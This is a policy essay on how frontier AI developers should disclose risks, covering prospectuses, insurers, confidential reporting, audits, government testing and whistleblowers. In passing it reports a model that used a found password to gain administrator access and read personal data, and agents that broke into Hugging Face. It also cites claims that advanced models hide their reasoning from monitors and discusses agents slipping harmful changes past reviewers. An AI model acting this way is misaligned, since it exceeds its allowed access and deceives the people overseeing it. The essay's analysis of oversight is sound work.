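Readers of the same document still got different totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure than Tully, while *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives $750 billion. They presumably included different contracts.

A dollar total isn't enough to work out any one model's training compute, but it helps when combined with other facts. More than half of $8.9 billion is over $4.45 billion, enough for about 32 training runs of 10^26 operations in six months at the $139 million per run estimated earlier. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less computation than one such run. Unless Anthropic's computing power costs far more than that estimate, most of its research budget must go on something other than training those models, such as experiments or larger models.

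### Four incidents and 69,800 words of warnings

The filing added much less about safety. Mills reports that in one of the four incidents, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. CBS News had already reported three of the incidents in July, in *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026), and the other in September, in *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* (2026).

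Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's listing documents. A company can be liable for leaving a required material fact out of a registration statement even if it did not mean to mislead anyone, so its lawyers have good reason to include every danger they can think of. Most of the warnings describe what might happen, without measurements. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic's ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" as the models get better at evading safety techniques. Investors can't tell from this whether that ability has already declined, or by how much.

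The warnings still have some value because Anthropic made them in a document it can be sued over. Anthropic conceded that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures, so it can't easily claim later that nobody foresaw this.

Critics disagree about how candid the filing is. Nolan calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. The filing lacked results for the third quarter, when growth slowed. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic was hiding them, because the quarter had ended only 26 days before the filing and the press had already reported revenue of $16.8 billion.

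Listing on a stock exchange could even lead a developer to disclose less elsewhere. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. A cautious lawyer could cite that risk to argue against publishing the next voluntary risk report.

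Outside shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders to force more disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. Other investors can still sell their shares or sue.

### Harms that don't reach the share price

A year earlier, Strauss and O'Reilly had argued in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that corporate filings should include only commercial risks, not the story of a runaway superintelligence (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025). Anthropic's prospectus included both kinds of risk, but it described each as a possible cost to Anthropic.

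Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm to society is $2 billion, but if victims could prove and recover only a tenth of their losses, the expected cost to the company is $200 million. Investors have a financial reason to care only about that smaller amount, and they can't lose more than they paid for their shares. If a release caused human extinction, Anthropic would pay no damages, because nobody would be left to sue.

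Securities law corrects the gap between what a company knows and what its investors know. It covers harm to outsiders only when that harm costs the company money, through courts, regulators or angry customers. Moini accepts this limit and calls securities law the wrong tool for AI safety.

Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement", in addition to its prospectus, about the harm its products could do to everyone else. He finds that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report on its public purpose, but he complains that its reports describe effort more than results.

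His proposal draws on a register of AI harms that he created, and some of his examples have nothing to do with Anthropic, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm and Kenyan workers who labeled toxic text for OpenAI. A useful statement would have to cover harms that Anthropic's own models caused or made more likely. No investor rule provides the staff to check such a statement.

### Conditions in purchasing contracts

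A customer can make disclosure a condition of buying, which corrects the information asymmetry with the seller. This works best for large buyers. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had 11,900 business customers that each paid it more than $100,000 a year, according to Tully. A customer paying $1 million a year accounts for about 0.003% of Anthropic's revenue, annualized from the first half of 2026, so losing that customer would have little effect on the company. Buyers have more influence if they agree to ask the same questions.

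State and local governments, as customers, have tried to get disclosure from AI vendors with the questionnaire that Kuehnert and colleagues studied. Vendors had an incentive to complete it, but the governments did not reject them for vague answers.

The US federal government is a much bigger customer. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain certain documents, including a model or system card and an acceptable-use policy, from companies that sell them large language models. It also told them to avoid demanding sensitive technical details such as model weights. Frontier developers already publish most of these documents, so the rule mainly stops a supplier from skipping them.

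Large buyers can also use their power for purposes other than disclosure. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. A developer that depends on government contracts may hesitate to publish information that would displease the government.

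Contracts also cover only what a developer sells, so customers can't set conditions for a model it uses only in-house. If the developer answers customers' questions confidentially, outsiders don't see the answers.

### Insurers as inspectors

Insurers are better placed than most customers to penalize developers that don't disclose. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance each year of a $500 million claim and a careful one has a 0.4% chance, so their expected annual losses are $5 million and $2 million. If the two types are equally common and the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge each at least $3.5 million. The careful developer can save up to $1.5 million by letting the insurer inspect its safeguards. The insurer will then assume that any developer refusing inspection is careless and charge it $5 million. This is the unraveling that did not happen in the salad dressing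 market, where it depended on shoppers.

Insurers can force disclosure only if they are willing to sell AI cover, and many are pulling out. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The think tank says insurance is now "regulating by withdrawal". Those exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. These businesses may ask the developer for better evidence or a promise to cover their losses, or they may decide not to use AI.

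Developers also have trouble finding enough insurance. Semafor reported that Anthropic was to pay part of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors from its own funds, and described a gap between what insurers can offer and what AI companies need. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Some of this may be temporary. Insurers made large losses on cyberattacks in the 2010s because they had little history to go on, and they adapted with higher premiums, narrower cover and better data. The same could happen with AI once insurers have a record of claims. But they won't have that record for catastrophes that have never happened, and disclosure about frontier models matters most for those.

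Insurers charge a developer for the risk of harming others only if the developer would be liable for that harm, and only up to the policy's limit. They usually keep what they learn confidential, so the public sees at most that the developer is insured. Governments can extend insurance, as the United States did in 1957 by requiring nuclear plants to carry cover and capping the industry's liability. But that takes a law, and the cap leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above it.

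### "AI Model Facts"

A short standard label would require much less of everyone. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that helped fund the campaign against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, has proposed one called "AI Model Facts". It would list basic information such as a model's developer, release date, training data period, intended uses, supported languages and terms of use.

The firm owns stakes in many AI companies, so it gains if the law demands little of them, but the label is still a reasonable idea. A two-person company could fill it in within an hour, and its fixed format would make missing answers easy to spot. Part of the problem with voluntary nutrition labels was that omissions were hard to notice. The label would also give customers who will never open a 28,000-word system card a little of the information that developers already have.

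But the label would include almost no information about danger. It has no line for risk tests, incidents or training compute. Most of its contents overlap with the basic report that SB 53 already requires for each new frontier model, and developers rarely hide their models' release dates or supported languages.

Adding a safety score could mislead customers because weak models can also score well, as in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues. A line listing serious incidents from the past year would be more informative, but only once every developer counted them the same way.

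## What should developers report in confidence, and who would check it?

Some facts about frontier models could help rivals or attackers, so they don't belong on a public label or in a prospectus. Someone outside the company still needs to know them, though. Tiered disclosure gives each fact only to the people who need it. The public gets summaries, regulators get details in confidence, and auditors inspect records that stay inside the company. The public can't check a confidential report, so it has to rely on someone else to check it.

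### Who would receive what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early and detailed scheme of this kind. Developers would tell only governments how they build their models, including the design, data, training methods and computing power, and what training runs they plan. They would give governments, other developers and independent experts test results, reports of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. This protects trade secrets, because rivals could learn from an incident report what went wrong without learning how the developer trained the model.

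Kolt and colleagues would share these reports only with developers that contribute their own. In the earlier example of two developers, each gained 3 from its rival's information even if it published nothing. Suppose instead that a developer sees its rival's reports only if it files too, and that customers know who takes part. A developer that files alone gains 1 in customers' trust and reveals nothing to its rival. If both file, each also gains 3 from its rival's reports and loses 3 by sharing its own, so each still gets 1. A developer that doesn't file gets 0, so each does better by filing.

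This is less attractive to a developer that is far ahead. If a weaker rival's reports are worth only 1 to it, its net payoff is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so it stays out. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could pay a deposit in advance and get it back gradually as they report, but a developer could refuse to pay it. The most advanced developer may participate only if the law requires it.

Safety information is also hard to separate from trade secrets. A better way to make a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage, and Kolt and colleagues don't settle whether other developers should hear about it.

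### One dangerous capability, five kinds of recipient

Suppose a developer discovers in testing that an unreleased model can break into the control systems of water treatment plants. It succeeds in six of 20 attempts, using a previously unknown software flaw. The United States does not yet generally require developers to report dangerous capabilities, but a House bill from June 2026 would, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The table applies Kolt and colleagues' scheme to this case and adds the maker of the flawed software, auditors and the public.

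| Recipient | When | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software's maker | At once | The flaw and how to reproduce it | Fix it |
| A government cybersecurity agency | Within days | Test results, how the developer trained the model, who can use it | Warn the plants, ask for more tests |
| Auditors | At their next visit, or sooner for a serious finding | The model, full test logs and records of decisions, all on the developer's premises | Check that the developer reported its worst results |
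| Other developers and experts | After the fix | The kind of test and the safeguards that worked | Test and protect other models |
| The public | After the fix | The type of danger, and the dates of discovery and repair | Judge how quickly everyone responded |

Kolt and colleagues would let developers send a dangerous finding only to the government agencies that can use it, such as those responsible for cybersecurity in this case. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* recommends that Congress fund a clearinghouse in the Commerce Department to receive such reports, decide which are urgent and pass them on. Such a clearinghouse could have helped Australia in September, when OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to an inbox for public tip-offs.

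The hardest decision is what to tell other developers. In Ding's model, confidential reports avoid speeding up the race only if rivals don't find out about them. Kolt and colleagues would remove the developer's name where necessary, but they concede that readers may still guess it. That is likely when so few companies have such a model. The agency could instead send every developer a new test without revealing whether any model had passed it.

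Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to report test results could discourage careful testing. A law could prevent this by requiring a minimum set of tests.

### Models that never leave the company

Many disclosure rules apply when a company releases a model, but some of the most capable models may never reach the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make the unreleased ones safe enough to release. Some people at the companies want to keep future models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones.

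The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap is. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

If either company never releases its best models, it will never have to publish the reports on them that state law requires at release. The state would still receive confidential summaries about internal use, but the public would learn less about the most powerful models, even if the company had good reasons for holding them back.

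Internal models can also be more dangerous than public ones because developers sometimes run them with fewer safeguards (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model, and for a test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against risky cyber activity.

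Charnock and colleagues would have developers report on internal use every 90 days, or sooner if it changes significantly. They prefer this to adding a section to each system card, because a company may use a model for months on research that doesn't lead directly to a release. They also include public models that a developer uses for privileged tasks such as AI research. Of the 16 or so questions they suggest, they would start with four:

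- What worrying behavior does the developer watch for, and how will it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards protect against the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Charnock and colleagues think answering these four questions carries little risk for companies. That seems wrong for the question about abilities, since rivals would learn from the answer how far ahead a developer is. A regulator should get that answer promptly, and the public could get it after a delay.

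A list of safeguards is also less informative than evidence that they work. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to report whether they have tried to make a model fool its monitors. They give the example of David Rein, a METR researcher, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic could have truthfully reported that it monitors its agents without revealing these weaknesses.

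### AI that builds AI

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) explains that the proposal would give federal officials a closer look while a government task force works out how to deal with developers.

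In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation had published a more detailed scheme, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which adapts the reports that listed companies file with the SEC. Developers would report to the government every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a significant change in how much of their research is done by AI. The scheme would cover any company that has started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the reports describe the company's research as a whole, they could cover a powerful model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

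Developers would mainly report figures an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power used for work AI does autonomously and the share of that work a human reviews. They could supplement these figures with their own estimates of how many researchers' work the AI does. They would also have to show that human oversight is meaningful, for instance that supervisors have time to assess each change an AI makes and can block it before it takes effect.

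The chance of catching a harmful change depends heavily on the share of changes that reviewers check. Suppose an AI agent makes 5,000 changes to a training process, ten of which are harmful, and reviewers recognize every harmful change they look at. If they check a random 2% of changes, they have about an 18% chance of catching at least one of the ten (1 − 0.98^10). If they check 20%, the chance is about 89%. But an agent that hides the purpose of a change may fool a reviewer who looks at it. Mills's sources said that some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for human monitors.

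In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) puts the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and doubts that legislators can define AI that improves itself. He asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training process would count. This is a strong objection to a ban, which needs a clear line between legal and illegal research. It is weaker against a reporting duty, because officials can collect figures on all such work without deciding which of it is dangerous. They would still need a common definition of "autonomous", or a company could report a week-long run as supervised because someone had briefly checked it twice.

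Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that these filings would help settle whether automating AI research makes progress accelerate out of control or eventually stall. Under the August scheme, the public would get summaries of safety testing and oversight, plus a yearly report combining the developers' figures. The rest would stay confidential.

### What auditors can see, and who pays them

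*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its training processes, use of computing power, security and safety decisions. Auditors could also interview staff and read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They might then publish a redacted report and give the board the full version.

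How much an audit proves depends on how much the auditors can see, so Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system. At level 2, auditors see more private information and examine the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. Only level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, so for now a clean report wouldn't prove that the company had told the truth.

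Outsiders already do some of this checking. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first review of internal risks across several companies. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to independent evaluators, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. But Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments.

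The most familiar threat to an auditor's independence is that the company being audited usually pays the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose the contract. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, the energy company that collapsed the next year, and another $27 million for other work there.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who hires and pays auditors can make audits more accurate. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that auditors whom factories chose and paid often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit,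 and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made the changes together, so the result doesn't show which mattered most. Checking an AI model for deception is also much harder than measuring factory pollution.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would have developers pay auditors' fees into a fund that the regulator controls. It would also limit how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one developer and require auditors to rotate. Brundage and colleagues want a body to inspect the auditors, like the one Congress created after Enron to oversee auditors of company accounts. Several of these researchers work for organizations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits, but their proposals would also subject those organizations to inspection.

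### Government testing

Government testers can check directly what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for national security risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had already let American and British government testers examine safeguards that weren't public. The testers found ways around those safeguards, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

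Testing a model doesn't show whether the company follows its own procedures. Americans for Responsible Innovation would therefore add permanent teams of government examiners, like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. Examiners can discover that a company never ran a test it promised, or that it didn't respond when a test showed its model had crossed a danger threshold.

Taxpayers normally fund government testing, so the testers don't have to fear losing a client, but they are open to political pressure. An administration might go easy on a company it likes or use a test to punish one it dislikes, and the current administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use makes that risk hard to dismiss. Published criteria would let outsiders see whether officials treat companies alike. But the White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August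 2026 and still had not published it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked for the framework's release.

In July the administration was also considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Finra, which oversees American stockbrokers, gets its money from the firms it regulates. Funding an AI regulator the same way would make it easier to pay competitive salaries, but would also give developers more influence over the testers.

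OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what should happen after a failed test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the evaluator OpenAI proposed couldn't block a model's deployment. Under Anthropic's proposal, which resembles FAA aircraft certification, the government could block or reverse deployment. Testers don't need that power to verify a report, but a developer has more reason to cooperate with someone who can stop its launch.

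### Whistleblowers and false statements

Employees can reveal what a company left out of its reports, including a test whose results managers decided not to record. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws often don't help them because those laws protect people who report violations of the law, and many AI dangers aren't illegal yet. California's SB 53 covers some reports of catastrophic risk, but mainly for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while training a model may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the law's narrow protection to late amendments. In September 2026, supporters were urging the Senate to pass a federal AI Whistleblower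 Protection Act.

Whistleblowers usually risk their own money to provide this kind of check. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who left in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. Employees who own shares also lose money if their warning lowers the share price, so they are less independent than they seem. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. But 30% of California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $300,000, so a similar reward there would be far less than Kokotajlo risked.

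Protection from dismissal is also hard to enforce. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. An anonymous channel to a regulator would help, though a company might guess who sent a report if only five people knew about the problem.

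Penalties for false statements make lying more expensive, but only if another check uncovers the lie. Suppose that admitting a problem would cost a developer $20 million in delays, and that a lie has a 10% chance of being discovered. A fine would have to exceed $200 million to make lying unprofitable. If audits raise the chance of discovery to 50%, the fine would only have to exceed $40 million. The developer would pay the fine, and the government would pay for the investigation. Prosecutors may be reluctant to bring a case against a company the government depends on.

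Criminal law can add to the deterrent in the United States, where knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime. People who sign reports they know are false could face prison.

Companies may also report less honestly if they fear being punished for what they reveal. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation rejects legal immunity, but would never punish a company just for making a truthful disclosure and would protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith. Its approach seems better for cases of serious harm. A developer shouldn't be fined for reporting that its model's weights were stolen, but victims should still be able to sue over poor security.

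### Secrecy, leaks and staff

Confidential reporting can leave the public uninformed, as happened when only the FDA had the full results of antidepressant trials. Officials may also hold back a report that makes them look slow, and nobody outside government would know to complain.

Public summaries and redacted audits would only partly answer this objection, because companies and officials would decide what to remove. A better rule would require the regulator to publish each confidential report by a set date or explain publicly why it can't. The regulator could also immediately publish how many reports it had received from each developer and how many were late, unless those numbers would reveal a developer's lead over its competitors.

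A government database of dangerous capabilities would also attract spies and criminals. Hackers took records on more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management in a breach that came to light in 2015. Exempting the database from freedom-of-information requests wouldn't protect it from hackers. The risk also grows with each office that holds a copy. If five offices each have an independent 2% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10%.

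Narayan proposes that New York share its reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would spread information about the risks without another law, but more people could then leak it. The most dangerous details should stay with the developer, where examiners can read them without taking a copy, because officials often need to know that a model can attack a water plant but rarely need the working attack. The details could still leak from the developer, but it has them anyway.

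Finally, officials may not have the time or expertise to use what they receive. If the rules covered six developers, quarterly filings would produce only 24 reports a year, which one small team could read. But examining each developer in all five risk areas that Americans for Responsible Innovation lists would take 30 examinations per round. The group expects workload to be a bigger problem than lack of skill, although AI specialists have rarely chosen government jobs.

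The proposal would start with government examiners, who would need dedicated funding and special hiring powers, and bring in private auditors only when enough good ones exist. Each developer would at first choose one auditor for each risk area to work alongside the government. Later, the government would assign a second auditor to replace its own examiners in most cases, but it would still do some examinations itself. This is slower than outsourcing everything at once, but it would keep the government able to recognize poor audits.

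The table sets out a workable combination of these instruments.

| Instrument | Recipient | Trigger | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of risk tests and safeguards | Public | Release, or wide internal use of a much more capable model | Auditors compare it with the full results |
| Report on internal use | Regulator, with a public summary | Every 90 days, or a significant change | Auditors inspect logs and interview staff |
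| Filing on AI that does AI research | Federal regulator, with a public summary on safety and oversight | Every quarter, and within four business days of a significant change | Examiners check computing records and samples of human review |
| Report of a dangerous capability | The relevant security agency and anyone who can fix the weakness | Discovery in a test or in use | Government testers repeat the test |
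| Shared safety findings | Independent experts and developers that also contribute | After a fix, or when sharing no longer reveals who is ahead | Recipients try the tests and safeguards on other models |
| Independent audit | Board and regulator in full; public in redacted form | A fixed schedule, a major release or a serious incident | An oversight body inspects the auditors |
| Whistleblower report | Regulator | An employee reasonably believes there is a serious danger or a false report | Investigators compare it with company records |
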